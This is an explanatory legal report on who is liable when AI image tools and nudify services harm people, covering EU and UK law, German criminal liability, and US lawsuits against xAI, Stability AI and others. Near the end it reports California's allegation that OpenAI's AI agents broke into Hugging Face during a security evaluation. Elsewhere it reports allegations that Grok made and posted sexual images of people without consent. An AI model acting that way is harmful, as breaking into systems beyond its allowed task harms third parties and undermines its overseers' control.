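National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. A nudify operator with annual turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, provided that authorities could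 find the operator.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used its DSA powers to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudify apps. None of these requests went to a cloud host or model hub. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported a day later that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the law, but a ban that binds mainly the operator does not by itself take an anonymous operator's site offline.

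### Compensation for victims

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over AI-related harm caused by someone's fault. It would have let courts, in some cases, order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. A victim who sues a cloud host that had been warned of harmful use must therefore rely mostly on national rules about fault and causation.

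Under the new Product Liability Directive, a person harmed by a defective AI system can sue its manufacturer without proving fault. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

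If the victim cannot identify a manufacturer, importer or similar company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that cannot do so within a month becomes liable itself. A reseller of a foreign developer's software therefore has good reason to know who its supplier is, but the rule does not help identify the reseller's customers.

The directive covers physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and some loss of data. A person pictured in a fake nude might qualify if she became ill, but she would have to show that the product was unsafe, not merely that somebody misused it. The fraud victims in case B could not recover their savings, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which will protect many people who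 upload models to hubs.

### Criminal liability in Germany

Companies cannot commit crimes under German law, but their managers can. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) asked when the people responsible for a model might be guilty if a user makes child sexual abuse images with it. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars analyzed hypothetical cases, first in separate groups and then together. Their conclusions are informed predictions about how the law applies, not court rulings.

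If a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and makes realistic abuse images with it, the user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only if they acted with intent. Under German law, intent includes knowingly accepting a risk that the crime will happen, but not carelessness.

Several details of the release affect whether a court would find intent:

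- State-of-the-art safeguards make aiding and abetting unlikely. For a downloadable model, the prosecutors and scholars look at the safeguards at the moment of download. For a service, they look again at each request.
- Terms of use that forbid abuse images are no shield, and may even help to prove that the provider foresaw them.
- If another developer modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to that developer.
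- A model whose stated purpose includes abuse images makes intent clear.

The second point seems a little harsh, because a sensible provider will prohibit abuse whether or not it expects any. A prohibition is much better evidence of intent if the provider did nothing to enforce it.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend hosted models over downloadable ones because a provider can update a hosted service's safeguards and stop misuse. But hosting also gives the provider more chances to learn of crimes, and a provider that knowingly keeps abuse images loses the DSA's exemption from liability.

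German law allows prosecution of some child abuse offenses wherever they occur, so it can apply to providers abroad. Germany also makes it an offense to operate a criminal trading platform. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think this offense might cover a platform built for generating and sharing abuse images, though courts have not settled its scope.

The study focuses on people who develop or publish models. Cloud hosts are less directly involved in the crime, and a German case suggests that they may be hard to convict. It concerned CyberBunker, a data center whose customers included illegal online markets. The court convicted its operators of belonging to a criminal organization, but not of aiding their customers' individual crimes, and Germany's highest criminal court upheld the result in 2023.

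The EU may soon require more uniform criminal rules. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional agreement in June on a directive that addresses AI systems specifically designed or adapted to make child abuse material. The agreement still needs formal adoption.

### Britain: model weights and infringing copies

Britain kept the EU's older hosting exemption after Brexit, so a British host also loses protection if it learns of illegal material and does not act promptly. In British copyright law, "secondary infringement" has a narrower meaning than American lawyers might expect. It means importing, possessing or dealing in an infringing copy in the course of business, while knowing or having reason to believe that it infringes.

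Getty Images, a photo agency, used this rule against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the country.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025), the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, even if training had involved copying, because they did not store or reproduce the photographs. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a computer file, could be an infringing copy. Getty won only a limited trademark claim over early versions that sometimes generated its watermarks. On that claim, the judge held Stability responsible for the output, rejecting the argument that only the user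 was. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary copyright infringement.

The copyright ruling greatly helps hubs, because if the weights had been an infringing copy, a hub that kept offering them commercially after a warning could have been liable for possessing and distributing it. The ruling helps less with a small add-on model that has memorized particular photographs. A week later, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized, so British and German courts may reach different conclusions about a hub's liability.

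For most other civil wrongs, an English court asks whether the provider and the wrongdoer shared a "common design", and knowingly making the wrong easier is not normally enough. In 1988, for example, the House of Lords held that Amstrad was not liable for selling stereos with two cassette decks, although it knew that many buyers would copy music illegally. A cloud host that ignored a complaint about a nudify service could therefore lose its exemption and still avoid liability. The victim may have more success identifying the operator, because English courts can order a company innocently involved in wrongdoing to disclose a customer's identity.

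### British offenses

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 also makes it a criminal offense to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offense covers an add-on trained for that purpose, but it does not cover a general-purpose image model merely because someone can misuse it. A hub that knowingly kept offering such an add-on would be at serious risk of criminal liability.

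Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has also been a crime in England and Wales since February 2026, and this covers the person at home in case C. The Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offense to help with a crime while believing that somebody will commit it and that the help will assist them. Prosecutors could try to use this against the managers of a cloud host that kept serving a nudify operator after a detailed warning. The host would probably reply that continuing an ordinary service was reasonable, which is a defense under the act. This defense would be hard to argue if the account had no other apparent use.

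The Online Safety Act 2023 imposes separate duties on services where users can see what other users upload, which should include a public model hub with enough British users. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for breaking the act. It can also ask a court to order payment companies, search engines or internet access providers to stop supporting a service that does not comply. The court can do so even if those businesses are not at fault, and even if Ofcom does not know who runs the service.

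## What have courts decided about AI suppliers sued for their customers' misuse?

American courts have decided little. Most of the cases against AI suppliers are still at an early stage, when a judge asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would support a claim. None of the rulings in this table settles whether a supplier is liable.

| Case | What the plaintiffs say the supplier did | Status |
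|---|---|---|
| Tennessee teenagers v. xAI and Stability AI | Supplied the model behind an app that made sexual images of them | Allegation |
| January 2026 class action v. xAI | Let its own chatbot, Grok, make sexual images of people who had not consented | Allegation, with procedural rulings that keep the case in California |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Google knowingly helped a company whose chatbot harmed a child | Procedural ruling against Google, then a settlement |
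| *Nazemian v. Nvidia* | Gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained the authors' books | Procedural ruling: the contributory claim continues |
| News publishers v. Microsoft | Contributed to copyright infringement involving OpenAI's models | Procedural ruling: the publishers may not add a new claim |
| California v. OpenAI | Failed to control its own AI agents | Allegation |

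### A model behind someone else's app

In December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user warned a Tennessee teenager that an acquaintance was sharing fake sexual pictures of her. Police arrested the acquaintance later that month. He had allegedly made similar images of at least 18 other girls and traded them online for abuse images of other children. On March 16, 2026, the teenager and two of the other girls sued xAI, which develops Grok and had become part of SpaceX the month before.

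The wrongdoer in this case is known, but the company behind the app he used is not. Huo (2026), in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, reported that he used an unnamed app that allegedly ran on xAI's technology, rather than Grok's own chatbot or X. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed by their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs call the app a "cut-out or middleman" and accuse xAI of licensing Grok to app makers, often abroad, in an attempt to shift liability onto them.

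None of the complaint's 13 claims is for aiding and abetting. Three rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child sexual abuse images sue for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. The plaintiffs say xAI itself knowingly produced, possessed and distributed the images. A fourth, under a federal trafficking law, is closer to secondary liability because the plaintiffs accuse xAI of knowingly profiting from other people's exploitation of children. The rest are state-law claims, including defective design, negligence and public nuisance.

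Treating xAI as the direct wrongdoer, rather than as the supplier of a tool, makes sense only if its own machines made the pictures, as the plaintiffs allege. According to the complaint, xAI never released Grok's weights, so every request from a licensed app must go to xAI's servers. On the plaintiffs' account, the photographs were lawful when the perpetrator uploaded them and became illegal only when Grok altered them.

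The plaintiffs allege much of this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but cannot yet prove. Police had told one girl's mother that the tool was xAI's. The complaint also cites xAI's announcement of a service that lets other companies build on its image generator, and names five customers. But xAI announced the service on January 28, 2026, a month after the arrest, so if the app used Grok at all, it must have gotten access some other way.

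### What a reseller changes

Even if the app did use Grok, the claims under Masha's Law require xAI to have acted knowingly. The plaintiffs argue that xAI advertised Grok's sexual features while knowing that people were using them on pictures of children, but that is knowledge of a general problem. If an app sends all its users' requests through one account, xAI may not have known that this particular user existed. The negligence claims largely avoid this difficulty, because the plaintiffs can argue that a careful company would have foreseen the abuse and blocked such images, whoever asked for them.

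The design claims fit the app less well. They describe Grok as a product that people download from Apple's and Google's app stores, that reaches them without substantial change, and that the wrongdoers used as intended, but this perpetrator used another company's app. That company may have added instructions that steered the model toward sexual images, in which case xAI could blame the app. The plaintiffs could answer that xAI could still have refused the request or withheld the finished image on its own servers. It is also unclear whether xAI's advertising of "spicy" content, which takes up several pages of the complaint, reached someone using another company's app.

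xAI's public defense is that users are to blame. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes a company statement from November that the people who tried to make such material were "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and working hard to get around its safeguards. The company added that it had promptly tightened its protections. It was responding to different lawsuits, but it would probably say much the same in the Tennessee case.

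In July 2026 xAI also sued a user, a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child abuse images. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as the first of its kind. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, the company relies on a clause in its terms of service and wants the court to order him to cover the cost of his victims' lawsuits against it.

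xAI can pass the cost back in this way only if it can find the user, the user accepted the contract, and the user can pay. Someone who reaches Grok through another company's app may never have agreed to anything with xAI. xAI would then have to recover its money from the app maker, which may be a small company abroad.

### The same app, a different developer

In July 2026 the plaintiffs changed their account of the app on the perpetrator's phone, alleging that it relied on tools from Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion (Michigan Public, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, 2026). Stability AI became a defendant, and two more plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, joined the suit. These two allege that men used Grok itself to make abuse images from the plaintiffs' childhood photographs.

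The app could have used both companies' models. But an announcement by Lieff Cabraser describes two separate groups of victims: people whose childhood pictures were altered through Grok, and people whose pictures were altered through apps built on Stability AI's models. The lawyers therefore now seem to connect the Tennessee images mainly with Stability AI. If so, the claim that xAI should pay for what a reseller's customer did has lost its leading example. Even though the police had the perpetrator's phone, it appears to have been uncertain which model made the pictures.

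xAI keeps Grok on its own servers, so the plaintiffs can argue that it failed them each time it processed a request it should have refused. Stability AI released its weights for anyone to download and generally cannot see what people ask the model to do, so the plaintiffs must find fault with what it did before or at release. The German prosecutors and legal scholars who considered criminal liability made the same distinction between hosted and downloadable models.

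CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports the plaintiffs' allegation that Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion knowing that its training data included child abuse images, added stronger protections in version 2.0, and then rolled them back because users complained. Stability AI told NPR that it takes its ethical responsibilities seriously and has "implemented robust safeguards".

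Version 2.0 helps the plaintiffs because it suggests that Stability AI knew how to build a safer model. In 2022 the company said it had filtered sexual content out of that version's training data. Academic researchers later found that a newer version produced a higher proportion of sexual images. They also found that version 2.0 was much less popular than the versions before and after it. The plaintiffs can use this to argue that Stability AI gave up safety for popularity, and the company can respond that people who wanted sexual images would have kept using the first version, which it could not recall.

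Much may depend on which version of the model the app used. If it used the first, the later decision to relax the protections did not cause these images, and the plaintiffs would have to rely on the training data and the original safeguards. That decision matters much more if the app used a later version. The app maker may also have modified the model or used a third-party undressing add-on. A victim in case A, where a nudify operator runs an open-weight model on rented servers, would face the same problem of proof.

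Control also affects what a court could order. The plaintiffs want better safeguards as well as money. If a court ordered xAI to block these images, the block could cover every app that uses its servers, perhaps within days. A similar order against Stability AI would improve future releases but not change existing copies.

Neither theory applies easily to a model hub, which did not choose the training data or weaken a filter. The claim against Stability AI would be most relevant to a hub that made a comparable choice, such as promoting an unfiltered version of a model after learning how people were misusing it.

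### Images made by Grok itself

The class action against xAI that began on January 23, 2026 involves no intermediary. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026), a woman posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. X left the image up for three days. Her claims include defective design, negligence, defamation and intrusion into her private affairs.

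By the summer there were four plaintiffs, and the parties were arguing about where to hold the case. X's terms direct users to sue in northern Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. xAI said that three of the plaintiffs had accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" on update notices and continuing to use X. It also asked to pause the case during related criminal proceedings. A federal judge refused both requests in September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The judge had earlier let the plaintiffs stay anonymous because they reasonably feared retaliation, Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

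xAI did better in New York, where another woman had sued over nude images from Grok. That case was due to move to Texas, and Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that a judge refused in July to delay the move. All these rulings are procedural. They do matter to plaintiffs, though, because a company that can choose the court may be able to choose a more sympathetic judge. A clause like X's should be less of an obstacle in reseller cases, since the person in the picture need never have been the developer's customer. Even in the January suit, one of the four plaintiffs is apparently not an X user. She says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child.

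Other plaintiffs focus on xAI's conduct before users made any requests. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action alleging that the company used Grok's abusive images to train it further. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok and X. According to Silverman, Oregon accuses them of breaking its consumer protection law by misrepresenting Grok's safety features and hiding known risks.

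A state that sues over misleading promises should not have to trace each picture to a user, so this approach is attractive when the users are anonymous. It works best against companies that advertise to the public. A cloud host that makes no promises about how customers will use its chips faces less risk from such suits.

### Google and Character.AI

These deepfake suits target the companies that develop or run Grok and Stable Diffusion. Google's position in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a little closer to a cloud host's. Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. She also sued Google, which had supplied Character.AI with cloud computing. The startup's two founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google.

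In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims against Google, letting Garcia pursue the theory that Google had supplied a component of a defective product, as well as a claim for aiding and abetting. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Tech Justice Law Project, an organization on Garcia's side, explains that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave significant help in launching and sustaining Character.AI and had actual knowledge of the dangers.

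The statement overstates part of the ruling when it says the judge held that a chatbot's output is not protected speech. She said only that she was not prepared to treat it as speech at that stage. Garcia, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never answered that question more fully, and no jury decided whether Google knew of the dangers or helped enough to be liable.

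The component theory could matter to any developer that sells model access to app makers, because the model is the most important part of their apps. The ruling is less useful against an ordinary cloud host. Google had a long and unusually close relationship with Character.AI and its founders, whereas the host in case A has rented servers to a stranger with a false name. Garcia also easily found and sued the company that ran the chatbot. The host in case A would look more like Google if it had assigned engineers to help the nudify operator improve his service.

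### Copyright claims since *Cox*

The *Cox* decision quickly changed the copyright cases against AI companies. Before it, a federal court had let music publishers pursue contributory and vicarious claims over song lyrics that Anthropic's Claude gave to users (Loeb & Loeb, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025). Contributory claims now require proof that the supplier induced infringement or tailored its service to it. Within three weeks of *Cox*, the Singapore company Nanonoble was citing it against Disney (Robertson, *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal*, 2026). The image generator Midjourney followed in July with a motion against several film and television studios, arguing that there was no evidence it had encouraged users to copy their work (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026).

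Some plaintiffs dropped all or part of their contributory infringement claims before a judge could rule on them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times’ contributory infringement claims fails under Supreme Court’s standard* (2026) describes OpenAI's motion asking the court to reject the newspapers' contributory claims. The newspapers then dropped their material-contribution theory. The local news group Advance Local and its fellow plaintiffs dropped their contributory claims too, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026). These withdrawals are not precedents, but they are decent evidence of how the plaintiffs' lawyers, who have a strong interest in reading *Cox* narrowly, rate their chances.

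The newspapers' case is relevant to cloud hosts because Microsoft supplied much of the computing behind OpenAI's models. In August 2026, *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* asked to add a new contributory infringement claim against Microsoft. *ChatGPT Is Eating the World* reports that Judge Sidney Stein refused because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaint. He did not decide whether a company that provides computing power to an AI developer can be liable for infringement by the developer or its users.

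The authors suing Nvidia have had more success. They say Nvidia's software toolkit, which other companies use to build language models, included scripts for finding and downloading The Pile, a large collection of text that contained their books. Nvidia replied that the toolkit was as general-purpose as Cox's internet service. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the court focused on the scripts and let the contributory claim proceed, but it was ruling only on what the authors had alleged. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) adds that the judge dismissed the vicarious claim but allowed the authors to try again.

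Arnold & Porter expect plaintiffs to look for specific features of this kind, and to search marketing and internal messages for signs that a company wanted people to infringe. An API reseller would run a serious risk of a contributory claim if its app had a button for drawing a famous cartoon character. It would be much safer offering a plain text box that accepts the same request, even if it knows that some users will make that request.

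### When no customer did the harm

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in a case that does not depend on a customer's misconduct. In July, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the model hub Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026).

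California does not need secondary liability because OpenAI developed the agents and ran the test. The state can sue OpenAI for its own carelessness without identifying a human attacker or proving what that person intended. The case would be harder if an anonymous customer had bought access to the same agents through a reseller and told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could then blame the customer, and the court would have to decide how far a developer must guard against people it cannot identify.

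## How do the new laws on sexual deepfakes reach infrastructure providers?

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), in force since January 2026, fits case A, the anonymous nudify service on rented servers, almost exactly. Under this law, a court presumes a company is liable if it keeps such a service running for more than 30 days after a victim sends it good evidence. Minnesota went further in August 2026 and banned nudification tools outright, but a federal appeals court halted enforcement two months later. The federal Take It Down Act requires many websites to remove intimate images within 48 hours, but it does not cover the servers that make them.

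### What AB 621 requires

Under a 2019 law, Californians could already sue a person who made and published a sexual deepfake of them. AB 621 also lets them sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" that conduct. Ordinary aiding and abetting requires knowledge, whereas recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk. A host that strongly suspects what a customer is doing and chooses not to look could therefore be liable even before anyone complains. The legislature did not define "recklessly" or "facilitates", so courts will have to decide how far this liability extends.

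AB 621 makes it easier to prove a case against the operator of a "deepfake pornography service", meaning a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create fake nude or sexual images of real people. Anyone who owns, operates or controls such a service counts as having made and published the images. Without this rule, the statute would cover only images made available to the public, so it might not cover a picture that a nudify service sends to a single customer. A court also presumes that the operator knew the person pictured had not consented, unless the operator produces that person's written consent. A notice on the site forbidding users to undress people without permission is no defense.

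Suppliers face a presumption of their own. It applies to any company that provides "a service that enables the ongoing operation" of a deepfake pornography service, if two things have happened:

1. The person pictured or a public prosecutor has sent the company enough evidence to show that it is serving a deepfake pornography service that breaks the law.
2. The company has not taken "all necessary steps" to stop serving it within 30 days of receiving the evidence.

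The notice must name the nudify service, describe in general terms what the company supplies to it, and give the sender's contact details. If the company prominently displays a customer service email or other reporting channel on its website, the sender must use it. Public prosecutors include the state attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys. A research organization such as ISD cannot start the 30 days itself, though it could give its findings to a prosecutor.

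In case A the operator downloaded the model once, so the hub provides no "ongoing" service that it could stop. A hub that runs the model on its own machines for the operator is in much the same position as the cloud host, and so is an API reseller that answers the site's requests. In case C, where a man makes fake nudes of a colleague at home, there is no service to cut off. The colleague can sue him for making and publishing the images, but the presumption does not help her against the hub. AB 621 does not cover the fraud in case B.

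Internet access companies are exempt when they merely carry traffic. The exemption uses a definition from California's net neutrality law, which concerns companies that sell broadband connections, so it does not cover a cloud host and probably does not cover a content delivery network such as Cloudflare.

### Case A, day by day

Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself that came from the site in case A, and she identifies the company that rents servers to the site's operator. The dates in this example are invented.

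| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | She emails the host's customer service address. She attaches the picture and evidence of what the site does, names the site, describes the host's role and gives her contact details |
| March 2 to 30 | The host checks the site and can write back to her for more information. A court can extend the deadline if a police investigation needs more time |
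| March 31 (day 30) | This is the host's last day to stop serving the site |
| April 1 (day 31) | The site is still running on the host's machines, so the presumption applies and she can rely on it in a lawsuit |

Neither the victim nor the host needs to know who operates the nudify service. The notice identifies the service, and the host can close the account whatever name is on it. The victim does not have to prove what the operator knew, because the statute presumes it, and an operator in hiding is unlikely to come forward to produce the victim's signed consent. This is an advantage over an ordinary aiding-and-abetting claim, in which she would have to prove the unknown operator's wrongdoing without that presumption.

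She needs the name of the host, which public network records may not reveal. She could send a notice to the site's content delivery network and ask who hosts the site, but AB 621 does not require the network to tell her.

A victim can sue over help the host gave before the 30 days end, but she has to prove that the host knew about the service or was reckless. The host could try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that it had closed every account it could connect to the site. If the operator returns to the same host under another false name, a court would have to decide whether "all necessary steps" included watching for him.

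Timing could also limit what the victim recovers. She can sue if the violation harmed her, but the site made her picture before the host received her email. The host would argue that its violation began on April 1 and caused none of her harm. Her claim is stronger if the site kept showing the picture or made more pictures of her in April.

If she wins, she can recover the host's gains from the images, plus either her actual losses or an amount the court sets between $1,500 and $50,000 for each work. The upper limit rises to $250,000 if the host acted with malice. She can also ask for punitive damages, legal fees and a court order.

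A public prosecutor avoids the timing problem because they do not have to prove that anyone suffered harm. The penalty is $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice. AB 621 does not explain how to count violations by a host. If each picture made after day 30 counts as a violation, a host would owe $1 million for 40 pictures, even without malice. If the whole failure to act counts as one violation, the host would owe $25,000, which might be too little to matter to a large cloud company.

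### Why the city attorney wanted it

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sponsored the bill after suing the operators of nudify sites. According to Mantzarlis, Chiu's office had trouble serving court papers on some of them and expected to win some cases by default. A default judgment may produce no money if the defendant can't be found. Chiu argued in *Deepfake pornography* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, that existing law let companies that helped such sites "profit off deepfake pornography with impunity". He also thought the penalties that prosecutors could recover were too small to deter anyone.

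TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill even after winning some changes. One amendment limited it to ongoing services, so that a company would not be liable when it no longer had a contract to end. Another clarified what a notice must contain. TechNet still objected to the central mechanism, which lets a victim or prosecutor sue a company that does not drop a customer within 30 days of receiving a notice. The Assembly had passed the bill 78 to 0 before the Senate committee considered it.

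Chiu's argument is stronger in case A. The host receives specific evidence about one customer and has 30 days to look at a website whose purpose should be obvious. If anything, that is generous, because a popular service could make a very large number of pictures in that time.

### Where AB 621 may fail

The statute does not apply to conduct that Section 230 already protects. This exemption changed little, because federal law overrides inconsistent state law anyway. Under Section 230, a host can meet every condition for liability on day 31 and still win. The companies that victims can most easily identify from public records are often those that store or deliver the site's pages, and these companies have the strongest Section 230 defense.

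The primary-purpose test is another limit. Indicator reported that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores and could make nonconsensual sexual images with 109 of them. Another 16 blocked only some attempts. The apps were presented as playful photo editors. An operator whose app also puts friends' faces on movie posters can argue that undressing people is not its primary purpose. If that is true, neither presumption applies.

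Victims and prosecutors can still sue over a general-purpose tool, but they have to prove knowledge or recklessness. xAI's Grok chatbot, for example, has many purposes besides making nudes, but the California Attorney General sent xAI a letter that relies on the same section of the Civil Code and includes facilitation among the alleged violations (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*).

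A host also has to judge whether the evidence is "sufficient", a term AB 621 does not define. The law doesn't penalize false notices or give the accused customer a procedure for replying. A host that earns $200 from a customer might drop him after any plausible complaint, which is the excessive caution Hamdani predicted for intermediaries. An artist who makes nude portraits with her subjects' consent could lose her hosting this way. The risk seems modest, though, because only the people pictured and prosecutors can send a notice that triggers the presumption, and a host can usually check what the site offers.

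Companies also make the opposite mistake. In *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a letter to Meta, Chiu (2026) says the company took at least a week to review 129 active advertisements that appeared to contain such material, then replied that 73 did not break its advertising rules. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had reported the advertisements. Chiu based the letter on child-abuse reporting duties and unfair-competition law instead of AB 621.

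### The letters to Apple and Google

In mid-July 2026, Chiu sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. According to TechSpot, the developers mostly advertised the apps as face-swapping tools, but investigators found that they could generate fake nudes or put people's faces on explicit pictures. Chiu accused the stores of aiding and abetting the sale of illegal deepfakes by hosting the apps, processing payments inside them and keeping a share of the money. He wanted the companies to remove the apps, end payment ties with their developers, and carry out regular reviews to keep out replacements. The companies had 28 days to explain how they would comply.

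Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) explains that the emphasis on payments is an attempt to avoid Section 230. Section 230 had already protected Apple in *Diep*, the case about a fake wallet app. Collecting money from an app's users is harder to describe as publishing the developer's content. In 2022 a federal judge in California accepted a similar distinction in litigation over casino-style games, letting claims about payment processing continue but not claims about hosting the games.

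The letters started the 30-day period only if the apps meet the primary-purpose test. Chiu is a public prosecutor, so he can send the notice, but the stores could argue that a face-swapping app is not a deepfake pornography service. Even if that argument succeeded, the letters would help prove that the stores knew about these apps.

Google said it had removed all five apps at issue in its store, and that it had already suspended hundreds of others and restricted searches for words such as "nudify". Apple's statement, in 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, covered seven of the eight at issue in its store. Apple had removed three and was closing their developers' accounts, and it had told four other developers to fix violations or face removal. The letters made both stores enforce their existing bans on such apps.

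Sherman (2026) reports in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that Apple later tightened its developer guidelines to explicitly ban nudify apps disguised as ordinary photo editors. Sherman, who campaigns for stronger action against the stores, calls this a minimum and points to a Wired investigation that found more than 400 apps that could make sexual deepfakes. By early December the city had apparently not sued either company. The letters got several named apps removed within days, but not the many similar apps that nobody had named.

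Revenue estimates also depend on what counts as a nudify app. Malwarebytes cites an estimate by the Tech Transparency Project of more than $122 million in lifetime revenue for the apps in the group's dataset. Sherman cites a later figure of $3.9 billion from the same group, but it includes Grok, whose customers also pay for many other uses. AB 621's presumption would probably cover only a small part of that $3.9 billion.

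### Minnesota's outright ban

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting a user "nudify" a picture with it. The law has no primary-purpose test. It defines nudifying as adding an intimate body part that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would think it belonged to an identifiable individual. It also bans advertising such a service. The law took effect on August 1, 2026.

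The state does not have to prove that the owner knew about a particular picture, and no notice is required. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The people pictured can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

This rule is much tougher than California's, but it fits the cloud host in case A less well. The natural target is the nudify tool's owner, who in case A is the anonymous operator. A prosecutor could try to argue that a cloud company is an "other service" that lets its customer nudify pictures. But the law exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, and a rented server can't nudify pictures until somebody installs and sets up a model. The exemption may also protect a hub that offers plain weights, though less clearly if visitors can use an undressing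 add-on with a few clicks.

The law is a serious problem for xAI, however, because its own machines make Grok's pictures and a user needs no skill beyond typing a request. The company sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* reports xAI's calculation that 100,000 unlawful images would cost a business $50 billion. This is the maximum, and a court could impose far less.

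xAI also argues that the law could cover shirtless men, people in swimwear and satire, such as a picture of two well-known governors as sumo wrestlers. This is less far-fetched than it sounds. Minnesota borrowed its definition of intimate parts from its sexual assault law, where the term includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The ban also contains no exception for people who agree to have their pictures altered. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* adds that xAI objects to being responsible for users' images even when it has safeguards.

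Ellison replied that a challenger must show that the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026). He also argued that xAI could not sue on behalf of its users. His first argument is strong against the sumo example, since most users of nudify tools are not making political satire. But a legislature could easily add a consent exception and define nudity more narrowly, as California did.

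### From refusal to injunction

The Justice Department filed a statement in August that largely supported xAI but did not explicitly ask the judge to block Minnesota's law. The department thought the law reached further than federal law, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank again refused to block the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he faulted xAI for waiting nearly three months after the governor signed the law and found that it had not shown irreparable harm. eWeek notes that xAI had by then modified Grok's image tools for users in Minnesota. Frank also thought the public interest strongly favored the state. His reasons had little to do with free speech, and he did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

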